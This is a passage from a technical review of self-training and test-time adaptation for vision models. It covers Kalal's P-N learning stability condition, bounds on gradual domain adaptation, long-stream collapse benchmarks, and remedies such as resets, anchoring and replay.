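The other remedy raises the share of human-labelled images in each batch relative to pseudo-labelled ones. With 500 labels and batches of 100 images, an average batch contained about one human-labelled image. Requiring at least 16 gave the network correct labels in every batch. Requiring at least 64 worked less well, with an error of 19.4%, perhaps because the network then saw the same few images too often.

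The remedies did not work well on every network. With 500 labels, one of the other two architectures still had an error of 29.5% when both were used. Randomly switching off parts of the network during training (dropout) and varying the colours of the images reduced that to 10.9%, but doing the same slightly harmed the third network. A car with none of the original training data also has no human-labelled images to put in each batch.

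Errors do the most damage early in training. In *Training from a Better Start Point*, Wen, Pizarro and Williams (2022) trained a small network to separate two crescent-shaped groups of points. Its final pseudo-labels were about equally accurate with 5, 10 or 20 human labels per class, but much less accurate with 2. After the first 25 of 200 training steps, the network corrected few of its remaining errors. Adding better labels for a short period helped most at the start. These results support the cautious first round of *MS3D++*, which left out standing pedestrians.

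Other methods try to break the loop by adding a second source of labels. In *CLS* (Yao, Shen and colleagues, 2022), two networks with different starting weights exchange their confident labels. Teaching a model to correct its labels is less dependable. *Rescuing Discarded Boundary Samples in Semi-Supervised Learning* (2026) found that learned correction alone did not improve results and could worsen them, although it worked well when combined with a rule for selecting useful examples.

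### Two rules that correct each other

Tracking provides a check that does not depend only on the detector's score. In *Tracking Learning Detection*, Kalal (2011) worked out how reliable such checks have to be. The thesis presents P-N learning, in which a detector starts from one marked box in the first video frame and learns from later frames. Kalal uses two rules, called experts, to look for the detector's errors.

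The P-expert looks for places where the detector missed the object. It assumes that the object moves smoothly and uses a tracker to follow it from the previous frame. If the detector rejected the image patch where the tracker places the object, the P-expert adds that patch to the training set as a positive example.

The N-expert looks for false alarms, on the assumption that the object can be in only one place in each frame. It selects the most confident patch from the detector's and tracker's responses and labels every patch that does not overlap it as background. The tracker then restarts from the selected patch.

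The P-expert and N-expert can each correct some of the other's mistakes. In one of Kalal's examples, something blocks the view of a car, and the P-expert labels a patch as the car even though it doesn't show the car properly. The N-expert finds a better match elsewhere and labels that patch as background.

### Deriving the stability condition

Let FP(*k*) be the number of false alarms in round *k*, and FN(*k*) the number of misses. The P-expert produces *n*<sub>c</sub><sup>+</sup> correct positive labels and *n*<sub>f</sub><sup>+</sup> false ones, while the N-expert produces *n*<sub>c</sub><sup>−</sup> correct negative labels and *n*<sub>f</sub><sup>−</sup> false ones. If the detector adopts every label, then

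$$\text{FP}(k+1)=\text{FP}(k)-n_c^-+n_f^+$$

$$\text{FN}(k+1)=\text{FN}(k)-n_c^++n_f^-$$

A correct negative label removes a false alarm, and a false positive label creates one. Misses work the same way with the signs exchanged.

The P-expert's precision *P*<sup>+</sup> is the share of its labels that are correct, and its recall *R*<sup>+</sup> is the share of the detector's misses that it finds. It therefore finds *R*<sup>+</sup>FN misses and creates this many false alarms:

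$$n_f^+=\frac{1-P^+}{P^+}\,R^+\,\text{FN}$$

With 100 misses, a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.5, it corrects 50 misses and adds 5.6 false alarms. The N-expert has its own precision *P*<sup>−</sup> and recall *R*<sup>−</sup>, which apply to false alarms. Substituting all four terms gives

$$\begin{pmatrix}\text{FP}(k+1)\\ \text{FN}(k+1)\end{pmatrix}=M\begin{pmatrix}\text{FP}(k)\\ \text{FN}(k)\end{pmatrix},\qquad M=\begin{pmatrix}1-R^- & \frac{1-P^+}{P^+}R^+\\[1mm] \frac{1-P^-}{P^-}R^- & 1-R^+\end{pmatrix}$$

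Each round multiplies the errors by *M*. Each eigenvalue of *M* is the factor by which a fixed mixture of the two kinds of error grows or shrinks. All errors shrink toward zero if both eigenvalues are below one, but they eventually grow if either is above one.

Suppose both experts have a precision of 0.9 and a recall of 0.5. The diagonal entries of *M* are then 0.5 and the others 0.056, so the eigenvalues are 0.56 and 0.44. In a weaker pair, the P-expert has a precision of 0.3 and a recall of 0.5, and the N-expert has 0.6 and 0.3. The eigenvalues are then 1.09 and 0.11. Starting from 100 errors of each kind, the model predicts:

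| Round | Good experts: false alarms | Good experts: misses | Weak experts: false alarms | Weak experts: misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 56 | 56 | 187 | 70 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 279 | 94 |
| 10 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 435 | 147 |

With the weak experts, misses fall by 30% in the first round and then start to rise, so an engineer who looked only at recall after one update would think the system was improving.

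The condition has a simpler form. The diagonal entries of *M* are below one whenever both recalls are above zero. In that case, both eigenvalues are below one exactly when the determinant of *I* − *M* is positive, where *I* is the identity matrix:

$$R^+R^-\left[1-\frac{(1-P^+)(1-P^-)}{P^+P^-}\right]>0$$

This holds exactly when

$$P^++P^->1$$

Precision therefore determines whether errors shrink or grow, while recall affects only how quickly. The weak experts fail because their precisions, 0.3 and 0.6, add up to 0.9, which is less than 1. A P-expert that is wrong 70% of the time is still usable with an N-expert that is right more than 70% of the time. If both recalls are zero, *M* is the identity matrix and the errors never change. This happens when a check only repeats the detector's output.

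### Kalal's tests

Kalal first tested the theory on a video of a car, using simulated experts with a controlled error rate ε, so that their precision and recall were all 1 − ε. This makes the eigenvalues 0 and 2ε, so learning should help when ε is below 0.5. The detector improved at every tested error rate below 50% and deteriorated suddenly at 60%. At 50%, where the theory predicts no change, it still improved somewhat.

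Another test used error-free experts one at a time. The P-expert alone lowered the detector's precision, because the detector learned only from positive examples and began to accept too much. The N-expert alone lowered its recall. Even correct labels can therefore harm a detector if they all correct the same kind of error.

Kalal then ran the real experts on ten videos, five of which are shown in the table. The F-measure combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), so a perfect score is 1.

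| Video | F-measure, start | F-measure, end | P-expert precision / recall | N-expert precision / recall | Eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian 3 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.98 / 0.78 | 0.98 / 0.68 | 0.32, 0.22 |
| Car | 0.08 | 0.90 | 1.00 / 0.52 | 1.00 / 0.46 | 0.48, 0.54 |
| Car Chase | 0.00 | 0.57 | 0.64 / 0.19 | 0.95 / 0.22 | 0.76, 0.83 |
| Pedestrian 1 | 0.02 | 0.22 | 0.81 / 0.04 | 1.00 / 0.04 | 0.96, 0.96 |
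| Panda | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.31 / 0.02 | 0.96 / 0.19 | 0.81, 0.99 |

All the eigenvalues were below one, and the detector improved in all ten videos. Kalal tested the final detector on the video it had learned from, so the scores don't measure how it would do on a new one.

Panda was the hardest case because the animal kept changing its pose and the tracker often lost it. More than two thirds of the P-expert's labels were wrong, but the N-expert was accurate enough that the two precisions summed to 1.27. The eigenvalue was 0.99 mainly because the P-expert had low recall, finding only 2% of the misses. With that eigenvalue, errors take about 70 rounds to halve.

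When the learning was run repeatedly over one video of faces, the results depended heavily on the threshold for accepting new examples. The table gives the final detector's recall, with precision in brackets.

| Threshold | After run 1 | After run 3 | After run 5 | After run 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0% (100%) | 1% (100%) | 2% (100%) | 2% (100%) |
| 0.90 | 1% (100%) | 49% (100%) | 58% (99%) | 63% (98%) |
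| 0.80 | 8% (100%) | 59% (97%) | 65% (95%) | 64% (89%) |
| 0.70 | 1% (100%) | 57% (99%) | 68% (94%) | 59% (93%) |

At a setting of 0.95, the detector hardly learned anything. At 0.70, its recall peaked in the fifth run and then fell. At 0.90, it learned more slowly than at 0.80 at first but had nearly caught up by the seventh run, with far fewer false alarms.

### What the model leaves out

The matrix *M* assumes that the experts' precision and recall stay the same in every round. However, Kalal's N-expert chooses the object's location partly by the detector's confidence. If the detector becomes most confident about the wrong object, the N-expert labels the right one as background and the tracker restarts in the wrong place. Both experts' precision can then fall together, and eigenvalues that started below one may not stay below it.

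The model also assumes that the experts make fewer mistakes as the detector improves. Suppose the good experts in the earlier example also added five false alarms and five misses per round, however good the detector was. Errors would then level off at 5/(1 − 0.556), or about 11 of each kind, instead of falling to zero. The model also leaves out the spread of labels to similar examples, and it treats the data as fixed, although road conditions change.

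Kalal's rule of one location per frame works for a single tracked object but not for a street full of pedestrians. A driving system could instead look for isolated detections, as Jin and colleagues did. In their hand-checked pedestrian samples, precision was 0.83 for misses and 0.74 for false alarms. These add up to 1.57, well above one, but nobody knows whether the precisions would stay that high after several rounds of retraining.

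### When correct neighbours outvote wrong labels

Self-training can also remove errors without a tracker, if enough correct labels surround each wrong one. Wei, Shen and colleagues (2020) proved this for classifiers under two conditions in *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data*. They call two inputs neighbours if small changes, such as a different colour or a slight shift, can make them identical.

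Expansion requires every small group of examples in a class to have many neighbours in that class. For any set *V* that makes up at most a share *a* of class *i*, the set of its neighbours *N*(*V*) must satisfy

$$P_i(N(V))\ge\min\{c\,P_i(V),\,1\}$$

where *P*<sub>i</sub> is the share of the class and *c* is the expansion factor. Separation requires that small alterations almost never carry an example into another class. The share of examples for which they do is at most μ.

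The pseudo-labels must also be reasonably good to begin with. Fewer than a third may be wrong in any class, and *c* must be above 3. A model that fits the pseudo-labels while giving neighbours the same answer then has an error of at most

$$\text{Err}_{\text{new}}\le\frac{2}{c-1}\,\text{Err}_{\text{pseudo}}+\frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu$$

Suppose 10% of the labels in each class are wrong, *c* is 6 and μ is 0.5%. The wrongly labelled examples and their neighbours then cover at least 60% of the class, so correctly labelled neighbours make up at least 50% of it. A model that gives neighbours the same label has to contradict the training labels on either the 10% or the 50%, and it disagrees with fewer labels if it contradicts those on the 10%. The bound on its error is 4% + 1.2% = 5.2%, about half the error rate of the labels it was trained on.

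At *c* = 3 the factor 2/(*c* − 1) equals one, and the guaranteed improvement disappears. The bound also limits *c* to one divided by the error rate of the worst class, so the best possible guarantee weakens as that class's labels get worse. If a quarter of the labels are wrong in every class, *c* can be at most 4, and the lowest error the bound can guarantee is 16.7%.

The theorem helps explain why so many methods train on altered copies of each frame. Stronger alterations give each example more neighbours, which raises *c*, but alterations that make a pedestrian look like a post raise μ.

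For a camera at dusk, expansion depends on which light levels the system has recorded. If the recordings cover the whole evening, each dim pedestrian has slightly brighter neighbours that the source model still recognises. If they cover only midday and midnight, a dark pedestrian's neighbours are other dark pedestrians, and the model may have missed them all. If so, no correct labels are close enough to outweigh the wrong ones. Separation can also fail in deep darkness, because a person and a post may produce the same few grey pixels.

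An operator can't easily check expansion, because the condition applies to all the images that could occur, not just a finite set of recordings. Wei and colleagues tested whether the condition is plausible by searching the images that a generator could produce. They found correctly classified neighbours for typical misclassified images. The closest matches among 100,000 stored images were much further away.

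### Following a gradual change

Another advantage of dusk is that it arrives slowly. In *Understanding Self-Training for Gradual Domain Adaptation*, Kumar, Ma and Liang (2020) studied a model that labels data from slightly changed conditions, retrains on those labels, and then moves to the next small change. They analysed linear classifiers that separate two classes with a margin, a gap between the boundary and most of the examples.

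Their assumptions are that a good classifier exists at every stage, that the classes stay equally common, and that no example moves further than ρ in one step. The distance ρ must be smaller than the margin 1/*R*, where *R* limits the size of the classifier's weights. If the old model has loss *L*<sub>old</sub> in the old conditions, the retrained model's loss in the new ones is, with high probability, at most

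$$L_{\text{new}}\le\frac{2}{1-\rho R}\,L_{\text{old}}+\alpha^*+O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt n}\right)$$

Here α\* is the lowest loss that any allowed classifier could reach in the new conditions, and *n* is the number of unlabelled examples. The last term shrinks as *n* grows.

If each step covers half the margin, the multiplier is 4, and Kumar and colleagues' bound on the loss after *T* steps is 4<sup>*T*+1</sup> times the starting loss, even with unlimited data. A starting loss of 0.1% gives a bound of 26% after three steps and more than 100% after four. A camera that retrains every ten minutes during a 40-minute dusk takes four steps, so the bound would guarantee nothing by nightfall. They also constructed a case in which the loss does grow exponentially, so no proof can rule out such growth without further assumptions.

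Under more favourable assumptions, errors don't build up. If each class forms a round, bell-shaped cloud of points, the clouds move slowly enough, and unlabelled data is unlimited, a classifier that starts out nearly optimal becomes optimal for the final conditions.

The experiments were also more encouraging than the general bound. One used human labels only for American school portraits from 1905 to 1935, then classified the sitters by gender in portraits from 1969 to 1973. The other used handwritten digits, rotated step by step up to 60 degrees. The table shows accuracy in the final conditions.

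| Method | Portraits | Rotated digits |
|---|---|---|
| Source model | 75.3% | 31.9% |
| Self-training on the final conditions only | 76.9% | 33.0% |
| Self-training on all unlabelled data at once | 78.9% | 38.0% |
| Self-training in order, step by step | 83.8% | 87.9% |

For step-by-step training to work, the images themselves have to change gradually. When the researchers instead mixed a growing share of fully rotated digits with upright ones, it reached only 33.5% accuracy. By the same logic, slowly fading light gives a camera useful intermediate steps, but a drive that alternates between bright streets and dark tunnels does not, even if the tunnels become more frequent.

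Regularisation, which limits how freely the model can fit its labels, was essential. Without it, a model can fit its own pseudo-labels by becoming more confident without changing any prediction. In a second run, accuracy on the rotated digits was 83.8% with regularisation and hard labels, 45.8% without regularisation, and 44.1% with soft labels. Arazo and colleagues got better results from soft labels, but they added a loss term that pushes each prediction towards a single class, which probably has a similar effect to hardening the labels.

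Haoxiang Wang, Li and Zhao (2022), in *Understanding Gradual Domain Adaptation*, replaced the multiplying errors with errors that add up. Their bound on the final error is

$$\varepsilon_T\le\varepsilon_0+O\!\left(T\Delta+\frac{T}{\sqrt n}\right)+\tilde O\!\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{nT}}\right)$$

where ε<sub>0</sub> is the starting error and Δ is the average distance between successive conditions, so *T*Δ is the total length of the path. The symbols *O* and Õ hide constants and slowly growing factors. The bound suggests an ideal number of steps, because every extra step adds sampling error but also supplies more data. In tests on four data sets, the final error first fell and then rose as the number of steps increased.

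This bound doesn't show that self-training is better than leaving the model alone. The lemma behind it holds for any fixed classifier, so it also gives a source model that never updates a limit of ε<sub>0</sub> plus a constant times *T*Δ, without the sampling errors that each retraining adds. The evidence for updating therefore comes more from the experiments and from examples such as Kumar's, in which the source model fails completely after two small steps.

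Label shift is another difficulty at dusk. Kumar and colleagues assume there is none, but cyclists may become rarer after the evening rush hour.

### When another update is no longer worth it

Kumar and colleagues also studied self-training when conditions do not change. Without self-training, the source model's error stays constant, but one round can double it, and the upper bound on the loss rises with each further round. Updating a model that already suits its surroundings therefore risks increasing its error for little gain.

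*Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (2026) finds that repeated rounds of retraining average out random errors but also gradually lose some of the true signal, which adds systematic error. In an experiment with moderate noise, the test error fell from 47.7% to 43.6% by the second round and then rose to 45.0%. With twice as much noise, the error kept falling because there was more random error to average out. The best number of rounds depends on how noisy the first labels are, which a deployed system can't measure directly.

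Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Test-Time Adaptation*, state what an update during use needs in order to work. Let ψ be the loss that the system can compute without labels, such as entropy, and ℓ the true loss, which it can't. They assume that

$$\langle\nabla\psi,\nabla\ell\rangle\ge\alpha\,\lVert\nabla\ell\rVert^2-\zeta$$

The left side is positive when a small step that reduces ψ also reduces the true loss ℓ. The constant α measures how well the two losses agree, and ζ allows for the mismatch between them. With α = 0.5 and ζ = 0.02, the right side is positive only while the squared slope of the true loss is above 0.04. Just after the car enters fog, the slope may be steep enough for updates to help. The slope flattens as the model approaches its best setting, and once the squared slope falls to 0.04, the assumption no longer guarantees that an update reduces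 the true loss.

Zhou and colleagues measure adaptation by recovery time, the number of steps after a shift until the model's excess error stays below a target with high probability. They prove that a stricter target takes longer to reach. They define excess error relative to the nearby model with the lowest label-free loss, so a system can recover fully by this measure and still make every mistake that its label-free loss does not penalise.

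Recovery takes even longer on video because similar frames provide little new information. If a car leaves a tunnel before its model has recovered, later updates start from weights partly fitted to the tunnel.

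## What happens over long runs, and what holds drift back

A self-updating model can work well for hours and then fail, so the length of a test affects which methods look safe. ETA, a version of EATA that skips unreliable samples but has no other protection, averaged 43.8% accuracy on 750,000 damaged photographs, compared with 18.0% for the same network without adaptation. Press, Schneider and colleagues found in *RDumb* (2023) that on a stream ten times as long, ETA averaged 1.1% and the unadapted network 17.3%. With a camera supplying ten images a second, the first test would last 21 hours and the second nearly nine days.

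### The standard tests

Most comparisons use the corrupted images of CIFAR10-C or ImageNet-C. The usual test presents each of the 15 types of corruption once, at full strength and in a fixed order, without resetting the model. Driving studies usually use the fog-to-snow test, often repeating it for several rounds. SHIFT, a synthetic driving data set, adds gradual changes in weather and time of day.

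The July 2026 survey by Maharana and colleagues compiles published results. RMT is a teacher-student method whose loss is less sensitive to wrong labels, and Hybrid-TTA chooses how to update the model for each image.

| Method | ImageNet-C, error (%) | Fog to snow, ten rounds, mIoU |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 82.0 | 56.7 |
| Recomputed statistics only | 65.2 | 55.3 |
| Tent | 62.5 | 54.2 |
| CoTTA | 56.2 | 59.3 |
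| RMT | 54.8 | 60.3 |
| Hybrid-TTA | – | 62.2 |

On the road scenes, Tent averaged 2.5 points below the unadapted network over ten rounds, although it made almost no difference in the first round. The drop probably comes from errors building up from round to round.

Maharana and colleagues warn against treating such scores as a measure of general ability, because the order of conditions is fixed and every object belongs to a known class. The driving test is also very short. Its ten rounds of four conditions, with 400 images per condition, total 16,000 images, or about 27 minutes at ten images a second. In newer tests, conditions return unpredictably and last for different lengths of time. Only some methods have results on these tests, and those results are generally worse.

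### A stream of 7.5 million images

Press and colleagues built a longer test, Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC). Every image has two kinds of damage, and from image to image one grows stronger while the other fades, so motion blur can gradually turn into snow.

A drop in accuracy on such a stream could mean that the model has deteriorated or that the images have become harder. To rule out the second explanation, the team used 463 million predictions to measure the accuracy of an unadapted ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, on each combination of damage. They then chose sequences that kept its accuracy near 34% (easy), 17% (medium) or 2% (hard). With three speeds of change and three orderings at each difficulty level, the test has 27 runs of 7.5 million images each.

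The table gives average accuracy in percent. Random guessing would score 0.1%.

| Method | Shorter test | CCC easy | CCC medium | CCC hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Recomputed statistics only | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 34.0 | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
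| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

CoTTA was nearly twice as accurate as the unadapted network on the shorter test but less than half as accurate on medium CCC. EATA, which adds a penalty for moving away from the source weights, was the only earlier weight-updating method that stayed more accurate than the unadapted network at all three CCC levels. But with a vision transformer instead of ResNet-50, EATA scored 38.5 on medium CCC, below the unadapted transformer's 42.0.

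RDumb is the team's own baseline. It runs ETA and restores every adapted weight to its source value after 1,000 updates. With 64 images per update, it resets every 64,000 images, or every 1.8 hours at ten images a second. Resets did little harm here because ETA reached its best accuracy after about 200 updates and then declined more slowly than it had improved. On separate kinds of damage, accuracy was 42.1% with resets every 125 updates, 46.7% with resets every 1,000 and 46.4% with resets every 2,000, so within this range it was worse to reset too early than too late.

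The team reproduced the rise and fall in accuracy in a model with only two classes. One direction in the data separates the classes, and the domain shift adds strong noise almost at right angles to it. Minimising entropy first turns the model towards the useful direction, and accuracy rises. The model then keeps turning towards the noise, because large noise values also allow confident predictions. Accuracy collapses while entropy, the only quantity the system can measure, keeps falling.

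### The same conditions, twenty times

A deployed model may meet the same conditions repeatedly, as a commuter's car does at dusk. Hoang, Vo and Do (2023), in *Persistent Test-time Adaptation in Recurring Testing Scenarios*, tested whether a model performs as well on the twentieth visit to a condition as on the first. They ran each method through the same 15 kinds of image corruption 20 times. A few classes dominated each batch, as they do in video. The table shows the percentage of ImageNet-C images misclassified on selected visits.

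| Method | Visit 1 | Visit 3 | Visit 5 | Visit 10 | Visit 12 | Visit 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 82.0 | 82.0 | 82.0 | 82.0 | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| EATA | 60.4 | 65.4 | 79.1 | 96.9 | 98.1 | 99.0 |
| RoTTA | 68.3 | 61.8 | 68.4 | 96.6 | 97.9 | 99.6 |
| TRIBE | 63.6 | 64.9 | 69.6 | 79.8 | 96.5 | 99.9 |
| RDumb | 72.2 | 73.2 | 72.2 | 73.0 | 73.1 | 73.1 |
| ROID | 62.7 | 62.3 | 62.5 | 62.6 | 62.3 | 62.5 |
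| PeTTA | 65.3 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 60.0 | 61.0 | 60.2 |

RoTTA, which stores a class-balanced sample of recent images, was still improving on its third visit. TRIBE adds the source model as a third network beside the teacher and student. Its error rose by about two points per visit at first, then jumped from 85.0% to 96.5% between visits 11 and 12. On CIFAR10-C, TRIBE was the best method over 20 visits, and its decline became clear only when the researchers extended the test to 40.

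EATA ran on 7.5 million images without failing in the earlier study, but here it failed within six visits, probably because of the uneven mix of classes. That mix makes this result more relevant to a car's camera than the earlier one. ROID, which keeps blending the source weights into the adapted ones, was stable on ImageNet-C. It was equally stable on CIFAR10-C, but its error was about 73%, compared with 43.5% for the unadapted model.

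Hoang and colleagues' comparison of their own method, PeTTA, with RDumb may be unfair. They describe resetting RDumb after every 1,000 images, whereas the original resets after every 1,000 batches of 64 images. If that description is exact, their version of RDumb never had time to adapt fully.

### How one class absorbs another

Press and colleagues consider a model collapsed once it is less accurate than the source model. Hoang and colleagues use a stricter definition, in which the model stops predicting a class that still occurs. To explain how this happens, they analysed a classifier that takes one measurement per object.

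Suppose the measurement averages μ<sub>0</sub> = 0 for poles and μ<sub>1</sub> = 2 for pedestrians, and the two are equally common and equally spread out. The classifier picks the class with the nearer average, so its boundary starts at 1. After each batch it updates its estimate of the pole average:

$$\hat\mu_0\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,\hat\mu_0+\alpha\cdot(\text{average of the objects labelled ``pole''})$$

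If a share ε of the objects labelled "pole" are really pedestrians, their new average is roughly 2ε. With ε = 0.1, the estimated average drifts from 0 towards 0.2 and the boundary moves to about 1.1. More pedestrians now fall on the pole side, so ε rises and the estimate moves again.

Let *d* be the distance from the estimated pole average to the true pedestrian average, and *p*<sub>0</sub> the share of poles. The researchers prove that

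$$d_t-d_{t-1}\le\alpha\,p_0\left(|\mu_0-\mu_1|-\frac{d_{t-1}}{1-\varepsilon_t}\right)$$

The right side is negative, which forces *d* to shrink, whenever ε<sub>t</sub> is above 1 − *d*<sub>t−1</sub>/|μ<sub>0</sub> − μ<sub>1</sub>|. If ε stays at 0.1, *d* is no longer forced to shrink once it reaches 1.8, and the damage is small. ε must exceed 0.25 to force *d* below 1.5. Collapse therefore requires an error rate that keeps rising, which the moving boundary tends to produce. By the end of the collapse, the "pole" class covers every object and has an estimated average of 1.

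In a simulation without added errors, the classifier stayed accurate. When the researchers changed 10% of the correct positive labels to negative at every step, the classifier eventually labeled every object negative.

### Signs that precede collapse

Real networks showed the same pattern. As RoTTA deteriorated on CIFAR10-C, it predicted a few classes more and more often. By the last visit it labelled nearly every animal "deer" and most vehicles "airplane". The classes most likely to merge were those whose internal features were already close together in the source model, so engineers could list the vulnerable pairs before release. On a road, these might be cyclists and pedestrians, or vans and cars. A detector also has a "background" class, and objects of any other class can be mislabelled as background.

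A system can count its predictions without labels, but the counts change with the scene as well as with drift. A car that joins a motorway, for example, stops detecting pedestrians because there are none. Running the source model on some of the same frames would help, since a pedestrian that only the source model detects is worth checking.

Sójka and colleagues found another sign of collapse, which a system can also measure without labels: the features of models that collapsed came to vary in far fewer independent directions. The size of the weights is a poor warning, because Press and colleagues found that its growth over a long run became noticeable only after accuracy had collapsed.

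With labelled test data, researchers can measure forgetting directly. One measure is the negative flip rate, the share of samples that the source model classified correctly and the adapted model gets wrong. Suppose the source model recognises 600 of 1,000 objects and the adapted model recognises 700, but misses 40 of the original 600. Accuracy has risen by ten points, yet the negative flip rate is 4%. In most of the long tests by Sójka and colleagues, this rate rose steadily when the teacher was a moving average of the student. The rate stayed level when they froze the teacher at the source weights. They measured it on the damaged images, so it doesn't show how much the models had forgotten about clear ones.

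### What newer comparisons found

In September 2026, Sójka and colleagues compared the average accuracy of older and newer methods on 20 rounds of ImageNet-C and on CCC, using batches of 64 images. AdaContrast is a teacher-student method that also trains the network to give similar features to different views of the same image.

| Method | ImageNet-C, 20 rounds | CCC |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 18.0 | 16.8 |
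| Recomputed statistics only | 31.4 | 27.3 |
| EATA | 43.3 | 36.3 |
| RDumb | 41.7 | 37.0 |
| PeTTA | 36.9 | 13.4 |
| AdaContrast | 18.8 | 2.4 |
| AdaContrast, frozen teacher | 40.4 | 23.6 |
| CoTTA | 52.8 | 8.3 |
| CoTTA, frozen teacher | 35.4 | 26.3 |

With a frozen teacher, both methods stopped failing on CCC, but neither did better than recomputing the normalisation statistics, which involves no training. RDumb, published three years earlier, had the highest average across the study's five data sets, at 53.3%. With batches of only 10 images, AdaContrast with a frozen teacher came first at 48.8%, compared with 46.2% for RDumb.

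These results conflict with two earlier accounts. Hoang and colleagues reported the opposite ranking on CCC, with an error of 64% for PeTTA and 75% for RDumb. A short reset interval could explain RDumb's weak result in their test, but not why PeTTA did so much worse in the later one. Maharana and colleagues write in their survey that random restoration keeps CoTTA stable over repeated rounds. CoTTA was the best method over 20 rounds of ImageNet-C, but on CCC it fell below the source model in both studies that tested it. Even on ImageNet-C, its negative flip rate rose from round to round. A version with a more slowly moving teacher beat the frozen one over 20 rounds but was far behind it after 100.

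### Resets on a schedule or on a signal

A reset removes accumulated errors whatever caused them, but it also discards everything useful the model has learned. Until it has adapted again, the car drives with a model that doesn't suit the conditions. A fixed schedule can also reset the model just after it has adapted, or long after it has gone wrong.

Mishra (2026), in *RDumb++*, replaced the schedule with a trigger. The system keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the entropy *H* of its predictions, and resets when

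$$\frac{|H-\mu|}{\sigma}>2.5$$

If entropy has averaged 1.2 with a standard deviation of 0.2, a jump to 1.8 is three standard deviations above the average and triggers a reset. On medium CCC streams of one million images, these resets raised average accuracy from 41.6% to 44.2%. The gain was 5.7 points where conditions changed fastest and 0.5 points where they changed slowest. Moving the weights only part of the way back to the source weights gave almost no improvement on average.

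The trigger responds to sudden change, which suits streams where the damage keeps changing. It may miss slow model drift, because the running mean drifts along with the model. The threshold also needs tuning, since accuracy was 43.5% at 2.0 and 42.8% at 3.0.

A car that learns overnight can reset without making its driving worse by starting each night's training from the source weights. Errors can still pass from one night to the next if the updated model produces the new pseudo-labels.

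### Anchoring the model to its source

Anchoring limits how far the model can move, so that it never needs a full reset. EATA does this by adding a penalty to its loss:

$$\beta\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{S})^2$$

Here θ<sub>i</sub> is a weight, θ<sub>i</sub><sup>S</sup> its source value, and *F*<sub>i</sub> an estimate of how strongly the model's predictions depend on it. The penalty is meant to stop the gradual loss of source knowledge, but it also slows adaptation. It put EATA two points below ETA on the shorter test by Press and colleagues. A stronger penalty isn't always safer. With the vision transformer, doubling β lowered EATA's accuracy on medium CCC from 38.5% to 16.5%.

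Small changes in important weights can alter predictions greatly, so it may be better to anchor the predictions rather than the weights. Hoang and colleagues tested both approaches over 20 visits to ImageNet-C. Without anchoring, the average error was 93.4%. A fixed penalty on the weights lowered it only to 92.9%, while a loss that kept the model's predictions close to the source model's lowered it to 68.1%.

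The full PeTTA method reached 60.5% by also adjusting how fast the model may change. For each class *y*, it compares the average features of recent images, μ̂<sup>y</sup>, with the source average μ<sub>0</sub><sup>y</sup>:

$$\gamma^y=1-\exp\!\left(-(\hat\mu^y-\mu_0^y)^{\top}(\Sigma_0^y)^{-1}(\hat\mu^y-\mu_0^y)\right)$$

Σ<sub>0</sub><sup>y</sup> describes how widely the source features spread. Ignoring the minus sign, a bracketed distance of 0.1 gives a γ of 0.10, and a distance of 1 gives 0.63. The system multiplies the teacher's update rate by one minus the average γ, so an average γ of 0.63 reduces the rate to about a third of normal. The penalty for leaving the source weights grows in proportion to γ. The method requires feature statistics from the source data, a small memory of recent images and an extra prediction from the source model. The researchers say it can't guarantee that errors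 will stop accumulating.

Su and colleagues use stored class statistics as a training target, pulling each class's features back towards their average and spread in the source data. In their tests, self-training without such a target did much worse. The statistics take little space, since the full covariance matrix for 512 features has about 262,000 entries, or roughly a megabyte per class. However, features that the system has already mislabelled will be pulled towards the wrong class's statistics.

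Freezing the teacher needs no extra data, but it can keep the student from adapting enough. In the comparison by Sójka and colleagues, freezing the teacher lowered CoTTA's score by 17.4 points on 20 rounds of ImageNet-C.

### Replaying labelled examples

Replay mixes stored training examples into the updates, so the model keeps training on labels people have checked. It addresses forgetting most directly. It requires storage, extra training and access to the original training data.

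*Online Feature Updates Improve Online (Generalized) Label Shift Adaptation* (Wu, Datta and colleagues, 2024) reports how long a related method takes to run. The method updates a classifier's features on unlabelled images, then retrains the last layer on the full labelled training set. On CIFAR-10, a step took 17.1 seconds, compared with 0.069 seconds for a method that left the features alone. Running the slow part only once every 100 steps brings the average down to about 0.24 seconds. The study deals with changes in how common each class is and doesn't test whether replay prevents collapse.

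A memory of recent unlabelled images uses fewer resources and keeps rare classes in the training data. But the model assigns those images to classes itself, so its mistakes carry over into the memory, and RoTTA collapsed despite using one.

### Skipping samples and separating conditions

A filter can keep the worst pseudo-labels out of training. ETA skips an image if the entropy of its prediction is above 2.76 (the maximum for 1,000 classes is 6.9) or if the prediction resembles the average of earlier ones. The second rule prevents a long run of similar frames from dominating the updates. Filtering also saves computation, but it leaves out hard images and lets confident mistakes through. ETA's collapse on CCC shows that a filter alone may only delay failure.

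Learning about snow can also overwrite what the model learned about night, a problem that separate adapters address. An adapter is a set of extra weights beside the frozen source network, usually 1% to 5% of its size. The system could keep one for each condition and switch back to the snow adapter when snow returns. At 2% each, ten adapters would make the model 20% larger.

Choosing the right adapter without labels is difficult, and a wrong choice can mean updating the night adapter on snow images. Each adapter also sees only a fraction of the data, and many designs need training on the source data before release. Maharana and colleagues describe several methods that store and reuse condition-specific knowledge, but the adapter results they tabulate come mostly from single passes, which can't show whether an adapter still works after its condition has recurred many times.

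### Fast or stable

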